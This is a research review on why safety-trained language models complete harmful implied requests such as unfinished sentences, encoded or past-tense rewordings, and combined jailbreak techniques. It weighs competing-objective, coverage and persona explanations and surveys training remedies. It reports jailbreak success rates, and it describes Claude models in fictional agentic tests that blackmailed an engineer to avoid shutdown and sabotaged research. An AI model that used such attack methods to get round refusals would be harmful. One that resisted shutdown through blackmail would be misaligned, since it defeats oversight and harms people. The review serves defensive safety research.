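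On average, banning the right answer cut its odds by a factor of about 1,100 in the model with 7 billion parameters, about 18,000 in the one with 13 billion, and about 6,000 in the one with 70 billion, so the effect didn't grow steadily with size. These averages overstate how well a ban works in general, because Wang and colleagues kept only sentences for which the model knew the answer and the ban cut its odds at least 100-fold.

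Even a cut this large can fail to prevent the completion when the ending is nearly certain. If a model would otherwise give the right answer 99.9% of the time, dividing the odds of that answer by 1,100 still leaves a probability of nearly one half. The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example, where the reward gap divided the odds by 403.

When Wang and colleagues banned the right answer, the models also tended to complete the sentence with something else. Their top choice was usually the next most probable answer that wasn't a close variant of the banned one, such as tennis in place of football. A refusal has to do more than suppress one word, because it has to stop the model from supplying any harmful ending.

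The models also did not seem to weigh truthfulness against the ban in any orderly way. In one test, the instruction banned an irrelevant word but mentioned California in passing. The smallest model's probability of giving California as the bridge's state fell from 96.3% to 17.7%. This error resembles over-refusal. Wang and colleagues think the model relies on a collection of rough heuristics.

If competition explains these failures, they should become more common as the banned word becomes more probable. Rana (2026) tested this in *Semantic Gravity Wells* on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. He wrote 2,500 prompts that each called for a particular word, measured the word's probability, then banned it and sampled 40,000 answers. The model used the banned word in 5% of answers when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

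That is good evidence that continuation pressure matters on average, but the pressure explains much less about individual prompts. Among words with an original probability of at least 80%, the ban lowered the probability by 90 percentage points where it worked and by only 19 where it failed. If the ban were always equally strong, it should have lowered the probability of these words by similar amounts. Some of the difference is expected because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the word appeared, but he argues that this can't account for its size.

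Rana also sorted the failures by how the ban had affected the word's probability. In 40% of them, the ban had clearly lowered it, but not by enough. In 33% the ban had little effect, and in 27% it had made the word more probable. Only the first group looks like a contest that the ban lost. The rest are closer to the case of the small reward gap, where the restraint is too weak even if there is little pressure to overcome.

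A model that reasons before it answers may handle the conflict better. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which players describe a word without using a list of related words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 97.4% of descriptions when it reasoned first and 72.2% when it didn't. When it wasn't told to avoid the listed words and didn't reason, only 24.7% of its descriptions avoided them. Taboo is easier than the other tests in one respect, because the model can describe a word in many ways and never has to fill a gap where a forbidden word is the expected answer.

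These experiments all put the restriction in the prompt, whereas safety training puts it in the model's parameters. They show that the pressure to continue text can override a restriction the model otherwise follows, but they can't show how often it overrides trained refusals, or whether a KL penalty is responsible when it does.

### Whether real training produces this conflict

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which real training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and choosing a good target but failing to approximate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that developers don't calculate the optimum by listing every reply. The model generates a sample of replies, and training adjusts its probabilities step by step based on the rewards those replies receive.

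Sampling makes it especially hard to train a model to refuse implied requests. If the reference model refuses a fragment once in a thousand tries, training will rarely sample a refusal to reward, and the trained model may continue the fragment more often than the formula predicts. Refusals learned on other prompts could carry over and make it continue less often. If the training prompts include no harmful fragments, training doesn't directly optimise the model's responses to them, so its behaviour on them depends entirely on how it generalises from other prompts.

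Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) ran the best direct test of the penalty in *Mission Impossible*. They argue that the penalty itself preserves harmful answers, because training can't rule out an answer that the reference model might give. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since a possible answer can still have a negligible probability, but it led them to a useful experiment. They trained one model with ordinary direct preference optimisation and another the same way, except that for harmful prompts they calculated the reference probabilities as if the prompt had included a reminder to answer safely. In the formula, this lowers the reference odds of continuing and leaves the reward data unchanged.

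On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate across plain requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. On a selection from AdvBench, another public set, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. Adding the reminder to every prompt made the model less safe, so the improvement seems to depend on changing the reference only for harmful prompts. The reference model evidently has some influence on whether a trained model refuses. But most of the attacks that had worked before still worked, and the change had no effect on one of the AdvBench attacks.

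Another limitation is that Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide which training prompts were harmful. If it did not label an implied request as harmful, that request would keep its original reference probabilities, so this remedy for competing objectives works only when a model has already labelled the request harmful.

Some recent models were trained by reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes dropping it "as a common practice" and says this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from Xiaomi, also reports removing it without making training less stable. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical when developers train on a learned reward model.

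*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the penalty's weight is zero, the objective doesn't depend on the base model. If refusing then earns even slightly more reward than continuing, the best policy is to refuse every time, however improbable a refusal was at the start. The 999-to-1 fragment would be no harder than the complete question. Wei and colleagues' claim, as originally stated, that the conflict is inherent in the objective therefore doesn't apply to training without the penalty.

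The starting model can still affect the result because training eventually stops. MiMo's developers, for example, limit how much each update can gain from changing a reply's probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. A model trained briefly without a penalty may therefore stay about as close to its starting point as one trained with a penalty. If so, continuation pressure would remain because training ended before removing it, and more training on harmful fragments should reduce it.

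The two objectives can also compete within the reward. InstructGPT's raters had to judge helpfulness and harm together, and OpenAI told them which to favour. If raters reward a model for inferring what a user wants and completing it, refusing an implied request may earn about the same reward as completing it, even when the raters fully understand the request. Removing the KL penalty would do little to fix this, and would make harmful completions more common if raters preferred the completed sentence to a refusal.

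## The view that safety training does not cover implied requests

A model can also fail to refuse when none of its objectives conflict. Next-token training exposes it to novels, manuals, forum arguments and exam papers, from which it learns the many ways people imply things. Safety fine-tuning uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. If the developers never showed the model a refusal after an unfinished sentence or an indirect reference, it may interpret such a prompt correctly but respond as it would to a harmless one. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

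Missing safety examples can explain why a model answers a complete question that only implies its harmful subject. The competing objectives view has more trouble with this case, because continuation pressure explains little when the question is complete. Missing examples would also explain failures on unfinished sentences, as long as safety datasets contain few of them. In the earlier formula, the reward gap is small because the model never learned in training that refusing is better in these cases.

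### When a better model is easier to misuse

The original evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who put their 32 harmful requests into a standard computer encoding and sent them to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% of the plain ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, mainly because it didn't understand them. Its replies were too confused to classify 91% of the time, and it also failed on a harmless request in the same encoding.

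Wei and colleagues conclude that scale can make this problem worse, since each new ability gives developers another kind of input to cover. But GPT-4 refused two thirds of the encoded requests, so much of its safety training carried over to them. Wei and colleagues also only infer that the safety data lacked encoded requests.

The argument about scale applies better to some implied requests than to others. A model that can't identify the host country of the 2016 Olympics can't name its capital, and the same would hold for a harmful question that depends on a difficult reference. Finishing a sentence takes much less ability, and small base models could do it years ago, so this weakness could exist before models became more capable.

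Wei and colleagues also found that training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But the model gave harmful answers to 47% of requests when each request appeared among several unrelated instructions. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks the researchers tried was successful.

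The proposed remedy is safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode a message can't flag it, and human raters may struggle with such messages too. A filter that looks for the word "Brazil" will miss the Olympics question. Parity is probably necessary for catching implied requests, but it isn't enough. A chat model has all its language ability available when it refuses or complies with a request, but safety training doesn't make full use of that ability, which causes the mismatch.

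### A gap that extra examples closed

Putting harmful requests in the past tense exposed a similar gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them drew a harmful reply. For GPT-4o, then a leading model, the success rate rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88%. A single rewording worked for 57% of the requests.

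These questions name their subject, so they aren't implied requests in the strict sense. They are relevant because GPT-4o answered most of them even though their grammar didn't prompt it to continue the text.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then added the missing examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They tested the model on the other 50 requests.

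| Share of refusals in the added training data | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 74% success rate comes from all 100 requests and the others from the 50 held-out ones, but that difference can't explain a fall this large. A few hundred examples taught the model to refuse requests it had never seen, provided they came in the form used in training. The training also caused over-refusal. With the mixture that first brought the success rate to zero, the model refused 22 of 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

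Andriushchenko and Flammarion class the failure as mismatched generalisation and guess at its cause. Refusals learned in English carry over fairly well to other languages, perhaps because a model represents the same idea similarly in any language. The past and present tenses differ in meaning, so a model has to represent them differently, which may be why refusals carry over less well between them. If that is right, whether safety training covers a prompt depends on how similarly the model represents that prompt and the ones it learned to refuse, and a person reading the training set could easily misjudge this.

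Other results from the same study fit this view less well. Requests about the future worked less often than requests about the past. They worked 61% of the time on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where past-tense requests worked 53% of the time. Safety datasets may contain more requests about future or hypothetical acts. But the models may also treat questions about history as more innocent, which would be a judgement about harm and not a gap in what they had learned. Results from OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, give some support to this second explanation. In the successful cases, summaries of their reasoning mentioned that a request might be harmful, and the models often answered anyway because it was about the past. So recognising harm, which researchers can also look for by probing a model's internal activity, doesn't guarantee a refusal.

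### Training a model to refuse unfinished sentences

Kim and colleagues tried the same remedy on unfinished sentences, with much less success. To keep their own test questions out of the training data, they took harmful requests from another research group's dataset and turned them into 1,000 fragments. Some fragments ended with a lead-in to a method, some with a lead-in to an example, and some broke off. They paired each fragment with an immediate refusal, even though this broke the sentence, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

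Among the lead-ins used in training, the tuned model clearly improved only on the method lead-in, after which it produced harmful content less often and began its refusals sooner. Its results on the other trained lead-ins changed little. Among the seven types that Kim and colleagues left out of training, the model improved on the one that sets up numbered steps but got worse on both measures for most of the others, though generally by small amounts.

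Kim and colleagues think the tuned model learned surface cues. The wording of the method lead-in is distinctive, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it appeared. The example lead-in is a poor signal of harm because people introduce examples in all sorts of harmless text. If they are right, the model never learned the general idea that it shouldn't finish a harmful sentence, so it couldn't apply that idea to unfamiliar lead-ins.

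That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the improvement on numbered steps well, because that lead-in shares no words with the trained ones. Both it and the method lead-in introduce a procedure, so the model may have learned something a little broader than a phrase. Another possible explanation is that these two lead-ins had the most room to improve, since they had produced harmful replies most often before the tuning.

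These results could have other explanations. The harmful questions in the test differed from those in the training set, so the weak results on two of the trained forms could come from unfamiliar subject matter as well as from the lead-ins. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training regardless of what the new examples contain. Kim and colleagues report no comparison with a model tuned on unrelated text, which would show whether training on refusals contributed to the losses on unfamiliar lead-ins.

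Kim and colleagues' most surprising result is that the tuned model improved more on complete questions than on fragments, although they had trained it only on fragments. If coverage were all that mattered, the model should have improved most on fragments. They see a conflict here between refusing abruptly and keeping the text coherent, which the base model had learned to do long before the tuning. They therefore draw two explanations from the same experiment, one about coverage and one about competing objectives.

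The conflict could produce this pattern even if the tuning taught the model equally well on complete questions and fragments. Suppose the tuning divides the odds of continuing by 10 for every prompt. A complete question with odds of 4 to 1 drops to 0.4 to 1, so the model answers it about 29% of the time instead of 80%. A fragment with odds of 999 to 1 drops to about 100 to 1, so the model still completes it 99% of the time instead of 99.9%. The improvement would be visible only on the complete question.

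But competition can't easily explain which fragments improved. Of the trained forms, the tuning worked best on the method lead-in, even though a refusal fits especially badly after it. Continuation pressure evidently didn't prevent the model from learning to refuse there.

### A refusal in the wrong style

When Kim and colleagues applied this training to Qwen3-4B, the model refused sooner, but the quality of its text declined and attacks on it succeeded more often. They suggest that the training clashed with Qwen's usual way of handling harmful requests, which is to reinterpret them as safe ones and respond to those instead of refusing outright.

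If the explanation is correct, a developer can't expect a set of refusals copied from one model to help another. But Kim and colleagues didn't do the obvious check of training Qwen on refusals in its own style. The tuning also damaged Qwen's writing in general, so the problem may just have been the wrong settings. The result does show that a model can refuse sooner without being safer. The delay is measured only in replies that contain a refusal, so it can fall while more replies turn out harmful.

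### How far safety training carries over

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa make a broader claim about the limits of safety training. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with known attack techniques that had worked poorly on their own. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and several together reached 71.4%. They conclude that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not in combination, and that developers can't cover every combination because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

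The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Shida and colleagues used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, and defined the success rate as a share of replies. But in their results table, 14.3% means success in one of the seven categories, and 71.4% means success in five. A difference that large between two sets of seven would arise by chance about one time in ten. Combining all the techniques also worked no better than the best pair.

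The study doesn't isolate mismatched generalisation either. One of the techniques presents the request as educational, which Shida and colleagues give as an example of competing objectives. They also propose a third explanation, that the combined tasks leave the model with less capacity for reasoning about safety. None of their prompts tested implied requests.

Developers with access to their own training data have reached similar conclusions about coverage. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they acted on their own with software tools, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned from next-token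 training when its safety data leave such a gap. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

Training on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user who faced a dilemma, worked just as well on the test and better on a separate, broader audit.

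For implied requests, this suggests that a model might learn more from explanations of why a completion would be harmful than from many more examples of refusing to complete fragments. This is tentative because refusing to finish a sentence differs from behaving well with tools. Kutasov and colleagues also think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. Implied requests may be too varied to count as a narrow problem.

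How well alignment training generalises is still unsettled. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic in December, wrote that it "often generalizes poorly". He was describing attempts to shape Claude's character, which often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and not refusals in particular. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported more encouraging results that August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training methods against ten measurable failures, a category in which they include giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in long test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so poor generalisation isn't inevitable. However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures, while a developer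 who has overlooked a type of implied request has no benchmark for it.

### Would wider coverage cure the problem?

If missing examples cause these failures, adding them should end the failures. Adding past-tense examples did, at least in one model, but adding unfinished sentences mostly didn't, even for two of the three forms that Kim and colleagues used in training. Defenders of the coverage view can reply that 1,000 examples with three kinds of ending are poor coverage, and that the model needs enough variety to learn what harmful fragments have in common. They may well be right, but if every failure after training counts as proof of insufficient coverage, no result could count against the view, so its defenders have to say in advance how much coverage should be enough.

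A fair test would also need harmless fragments with the same lead-ins as the harmful ones. Otherwise the model can succeed in training by refusing whenever it sees a certain lead-in, and will then refuse to finish harmless sentences too, such as one about red wine on a tablecloth.

With such a training set, the two views make different predictions. Below, a familiar form is one that the safety examples cover well.

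| Harmful prompt | Coverage view | Competing objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar form, refusal fits the grammar | Refuses | Refuses |
| Familiar form, refusal breaks the sentence | Refuses | Often completes |
| Unfamiliar form, refusal fits the grammar | Often answers | Refuses |
| Unfamiliar form, refusal breaks the sentence | Often completes | Often completes |

The views differ in the two middle rows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion come close to testing the third row, and their results favour the coverage view, though a model's tendency to be helpful about history could also have played a part. Kim and colleagues offer mixed evidence on the second row, since one trained lead-in improved and the other trained forms hardly changed.

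Researchers could distinguish the two explanations more clearly by training copies of one model on different numbers of lead-ins and measuring how strongly the base model favours continuing each test fragment. If poor coverage explains all the failures, they should disappear on well-covered forms, even where the base model strongly favours continuing. If the objectives compete, the remaining failures should be concentrated on the fragments the base model most strongly favours continuing, and a smaller KL penalty should reduce them. Both causes may well contribute, in which case the model would need more examples to learn to refuse those fragments.

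## The view that the model predicts what an assistant character would write

One can read a chat model's next-token probabilities, including those that lead to a refusal, as a prediction of what some author would write next. In an ordinary chat, the most likely author is a helpful and careful assistant, who would refuse to answer a harmful question. An unfinished sentence may look more like part of a manual or a forum post, whose author would finish it.

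People who hold this view think a chat model has one set of output probabilities, which safety training has changed. They don't think an older tendency to predict text competes with a newer tendency to refuse. An implied request succeeds when it changes who seems to be writing, or what kind of document the text seems to come from.

### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat program as playing a character. The program's opening instructions outline the character, and the conversation then adds to or replaces that outline. The paper compares the program to an improvising actor because it doesn't commit to one character in advance.

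Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object keeps it in mind until the end, but a chat model with nowhere to write the object down just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work similarly. Many remain possible at any point, and each new sentence makes some less likely.

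Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the characters a model plays from the program that produces them, which they call a simulator. A character can have goals within the text, but the simulator has none. When a jailbreak gets abuse out of a chatbot, it shows that the training text included abusive people, not that the chatbot has a hidden self with its own agenda. However, they limited their argument to base models, so applying it to a model trained to refuse needs further support.

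Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, make that extension in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a base model learns to write many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. To predict an example's effect, they ask what sort of person would give that reply to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that person.

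The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then wrote that it wanted to harm people. This side effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for flawed code, although the code was essentially the same. Flawed code probably comes from a malicious or careless writer if nobody asked for the flaws, but not if the writer was only following instructions. The difference in the model's behavior is hard to explain by looking only at which outputs the training made more probable.

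### How a fragment can change the author

The idea is easy to write down. Let *c* stand for a possible author, including the kind of document that author is writing. The probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The probability that the model gives a reply is an average of each possible author's chance of writing it, weighted by how likely that author is given the prompt. This formula describes the model's output, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model stores anything like a list of characters.

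Suppose there are only two possible authors, an assistant who refuses 99% of harmful requests and an ordinary writer who always continues the text. After a complete question in a chat, there is a 99% chance that the assistant is writing, so the model gives harmful content about 2% of the time. Now suppose that unfinished sentences are 50 times as common in ordinary documents as in messages to an assistant. By Bayes' rule, an unfinished sentence lowers the odds that the assistant is writing from 99:1 to about 2:1, and the model completes a harmful sentence about 34% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how an unfinished sentence could draw out harmful content even if the assistant is as careful as before.

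Marks and colleagues give harmless examples of models that seem to mistake one kind of document for another. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the chat format, it closed a quotation mark and wrote the technical data at the end of a programming file, as if the request had been a line in that file. Something similar can happen inside the chat format, because the chat template makes the assistant the likely author but doesn't guarantee it. When a user's whole message was a placeholder of the kind programmers put in code, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of a program.

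The model updates in the same way on its own reply as it writes. A reply that begins by complying makes a compliant author more probable, so Marks and colleagues expect the rest of the reply to comply too. This explanation of autoregressive consistency fits badly with Kim and colleagues' finding that many models finish a harmful sentence and then refuse.

This view might be compatible with a model completing a harmful sentence before refusing, if the model writes the rest of the sentence as the user's words and the assistant's reply begins only after the full stop. Researchers could check this by reading the refusals that follow, which should treat the completed sentence as something the user said. Some of them should retract the sentence if the assistant instead wrote it and then changed course.

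This account also helps explain why, when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse fragments, it improved more on complete questions than on fragments. Perhaps the training made the assistant stricter without making the model much more likely to continue a fragment as the assistant. In the example above, suppose the assistant's own rate of compliance fell from 30% to 5%. The model's harmful rate would fall by 25 percentage points on the complete question, but by only 17 on the fragment, where someone other than the assistant is often the author. Still, training on fragments should have taught the model that the assistant does speak after them, and this account doesn't explain why it mostly didn't.

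The effect of a specialist context is easier to explain. After a long discussion of a research paper, the likely author of the next reply is a colleague who assumes that questions have a legitimate purpose, which is close to what Hung and colleagues suggested. The safer lead-ins are harder to explain. A writer who has just introduced a correction may well be careful, but a hypothetical lead-in could suggest either a cautious writer or a thriller writer, and it is too easy to pick whichever fits the result.

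### Whether a model cares about prediction

People who hold this view disagree over whether a model cares about predicting text. Some say that a base model cares about nothing else, because training rewarded only prediction. In their view, it writes about characters who plan ahead only because the text it learned from contains people who plan.

Others object that this misdescribes most of the network. Training compares only the final output at each position with the next token. The earlier layers also pass information to later positions, so much of what they compute helps predict later text. Defenders of the view reply that every correction during training still starts from an error in predicting a single token. Both points are true, but they don't settle whether the model has a goal.

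Whether a base model cares about prediction depends on what caring means. If it means that training shaped the model to do something, a base model cares about prediction almost by definition. If it means acting to bring something about, a model that cared about accurate prediction should make its text easier to predict whenever it could. Next-token training gives it no practice at that, because the model only predicts existing text and nothing it generates can change its loss.

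Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores whole replies that the model wrote itself, so a chat model could learn to steer a reply toward a good score. Some people who say that base models only predict text think they can see chat models doing this. They describe models that seem about to tell an offensive joke but then avoid it and deliver a lecture instead. If fine-tuning does create such a goal, that goal favours refusal and wouldn't explain a tendency to finish harmful sentences.

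Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on where an assistant's goals come from. At one end is the view that the underlying model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other is the view that the model is like an alien creature, often called a shoggoth after a fictional monster, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. A view in between is that training builds a simple router, a mechanism that chooses which character replies. The researchers are unsure which view is closest to the truth.

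The router idea is plausible for refusals. Safety training might teach the model to send requests it recognises as harmful to a character who refuses. A fragment it doesn't recognise as harmful would then go to an ordinary helpful character, who would complete it. The model's outputs alone wouldn't distinguish this from mismatched generalisation.

### Where this parts from competing objectives

The claim that a model has competing objectives could mean that developers trained it on several objectives that conflict on some prompts, as Wei and colleagues argued, or that the finished model still pursues several goals, including a goal of continuing text. People who hold the character view can accept the claim about training, and they also accept that the base model's probabilities persist in the finished model. But they deny that the finished model has a goal of continuing text.

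The earlier formula for training with a KL penalty supports them on this point. Its solution is a single set of probabilities, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret as an updated belief. Marks and colleagues describe training similarly.

For any one prompt, then, the two accounts can differ only in wording. Suppose the reference model's odds of finishing a sentence rather than refusing are 999 to 1. One person may explain this by saying that a refusal is improbable as text, and another by saying that the most likely author is someone who would finish. The reward divides the odds by the same number under either explanation, so the trained model completes the sentence equally often.

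The accounts can lead to different predictions for prompts that safety training didn't include. The formula treats each prompt separately and doesn't describe how a refusal learned on one carries over to another. If the result depends on how strongly the base model tends to complete the text, safety training should fail wherever that tendency is strongest. If it depends on who seems to be writing, refusals should carry over best to text that seems to be the assistant's. Researchers could test this with pairs of fragments that the base model is equally likely to complete, one of which reads like part of a conversation with an assistant and the other like part of a manual. If the character view is right, safety training should reduce completions of the conversational fragment more, even if it included neither kind.

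In a study of bad behaviour in fictional scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues made a related comparison by changing only the name of an AI system that could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly fairly often when the system was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. A name has little to do with continuation pressure, so the difference looks like an effect of character. But the safety training was about Claude, so the difference could also come from a gap in what that training covered.

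### What a chat model writes outside its own turn

A strict version of the character view holds that refusing is a trait of the Assistant and that the fine-tuned model otherwise just predicts text. If so, the model should produce harmful text as readily as any other text when the Assistant isn't the one writing it. Marks and colleagues found two kinds of case where this prediction fails.

In one experiment, they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and stopped just before the result. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other was a harmful one it tends to avoid. When heads meant the preferred task, the model continued the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over 50 versions with different tasks and sides of the coin, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers. The base model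 usually assigned the two outcomes about equal probability. Safety training had therefore changed how the model finished a sentence in the user's turn.

The other case is closer to an implied request. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for making a biological weapon, as a plain document with no chat format. Both the opening text and the type of document made more instructions the likely continuation, but the model immediately changed the subject every time. Marks and colleagues say that fine-tuned models are generally very resistant to writing certain kinds of extremely harmful content, even outside the Assistant's turn.

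This counts against the strict version, and against any simple claim that safety training can't affect how a model completes unfinished text. But it is only one opening, from a category where developers probably try hardest to prevent harmful output. Marks and colleagues don't say how many times they ran it or how the base model completed it. Kim and colleagues' results on fraud, malware and privacy suggest that resistance is much weaker for more ordinary harms, at least in small open-weight models.

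Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into whatever else the model writes. They also cite evidence that fine-tuned models contain some internal features that their base models lack. These made up less than 1% of the features in one study, but they often relate to refusal. If so, training may add part of the refusal behavior, which would then be only partly a trait of a character the base model could already write. They conclude that the purely predictive reading is too strong.

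Allowing the Assistant's traits to leak outside its turn is a reasonable concession, but it makes the view harder to test, because a refusal there and the lack of one would both fit the view. To test it, someone would have to say in advance which traits leak and how far.

### Adding safety to the first stage of training

If a model's behaviour depends on the characters and documents it has learned to expect, developers could change the text it learns from to change that behaviour. Wei and colleagues proposed something similar for a different reason, because they thought the conflict began with the training objective. If the remedy worked, it therefore wouldn't show which account is right.

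*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test on models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In the method that worked best overall, a classifier scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a tag in front of each sentence to mark it as good or bad. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but when it generated text, the researchers put the "good" tag first. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

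Korbak and colleagues also tried training normally on the first 50% or 90% of the text and adding tags only to the rest. Both did worse than using tags from the start. On a similar task, avoiding personal details such as addresses, the fully tagged model took ten rounds of automated attack to do as badly as a later-tagged model did after one. But its scores kept getting worse with each round, with no clear sign of levelling off.

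In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a broader version on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and used another model to rewrite much of the harmful material with explanations of the risks. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, then rewrote these as moral lessons in the style of educational web pages. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages so that the software could later avoid text likely to lead to the tag.

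The dialogues often labeled the speakers with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, instead of user and assistant. This makes sense on the character view, because it presents refusing as something many people do, so the model needn't learn it as one character's habit.

They tested the models at three points. Before any chat training, they gave them harmful requests rewritten as text to complete. The attack success rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary text and 11% for the safety-trained one. Next, they gave both models the usual chat and safety training and tested them on standard sets of harmful requests, where they describe every rate as near zero. Finally, they fine-tuned both models on harmless school mathematics problems and tested them again, and the rates were 38.8% and 8.4%. They also say that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled at this step, which would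 put its earlier "near zero" rate at about 10%.

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so the last test is a good measure of how deep the safety training goes. Maini and colleagues used it to compare the ingredients.

| Text in the first stage of training | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
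| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. By their figures, the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the moral lessons by 5.1, although they say the lessons brought the largest gain. Since they added the types of training data in a fixed order, the lessons might have lowered the rate more on their own.

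The warning tags account for most of the remaining fall, to about 8%. When the researchers added tags only during the later chat training, the rate was about 30%, so the timing evidently matters. A test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful showed no increase in over-refusal, although the researchers mention a modest increase elsewhere in the paper.

None of this isolates the effect of character, because a refusal dialogue is also an extra safety example, and extra safety examples should help under the coverage view too. The result fits the idea, shared by all three explanations, that the first stage of training affects how durable refusals are.

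### Rewarding a safe continuation

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta went further in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* by changing the training objective. They used a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters and split web documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A stronger model judged several continuations, which could include the original text, a safer rewrite and the Llama model's own attempts, and training favoured the best one. The harmful openings stayed in the data, so the model was trained to follow a harmful opening with a safe continuation.

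That is close to the skill a model needs to handle implied requests. The table gives a safety score out of 100, averaged over five test sets. It also shows how often a judge preferred the model's continuation of ordinary text to one from the original Llama model.

| Training | Safety score | Preferred to original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 76.9 | 50.0% |
| More next-token training on web text | 75.5 | 54.5% |
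| More training, with judged continuations | 91.1 | 73.6% |
| From scratch, next-token training | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| From scratch, next-token training on rewrites | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| From scratch, with judged continuations | 97.5 | 32.4% |

For the models trained from scratch, nearly all the gain in safety came from training on the rewritten text with the ordinary next-token loss. The judge mainly improved the quality of the writing. This supports the idea that developers can change what a model does by changing what it learns to predict, without changing the kind of objective it is trained on.

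The safety scores can mislead because bad writing can look safe. The model trained from scratch on ordinary web text scored higher for safety than the original Llama model, but the judge almost never preferred its writing. In another run, Tan and colleagues found that a model had begun producing meaningless strings, which were perfectly safe. The safety gain in the already trained Llama model is more convincing because its writing also improved. Training that model on the rewrites alone raised its safety score to only about 85, so judging the model's own attempts mattered more.

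### Stories about good AI systems

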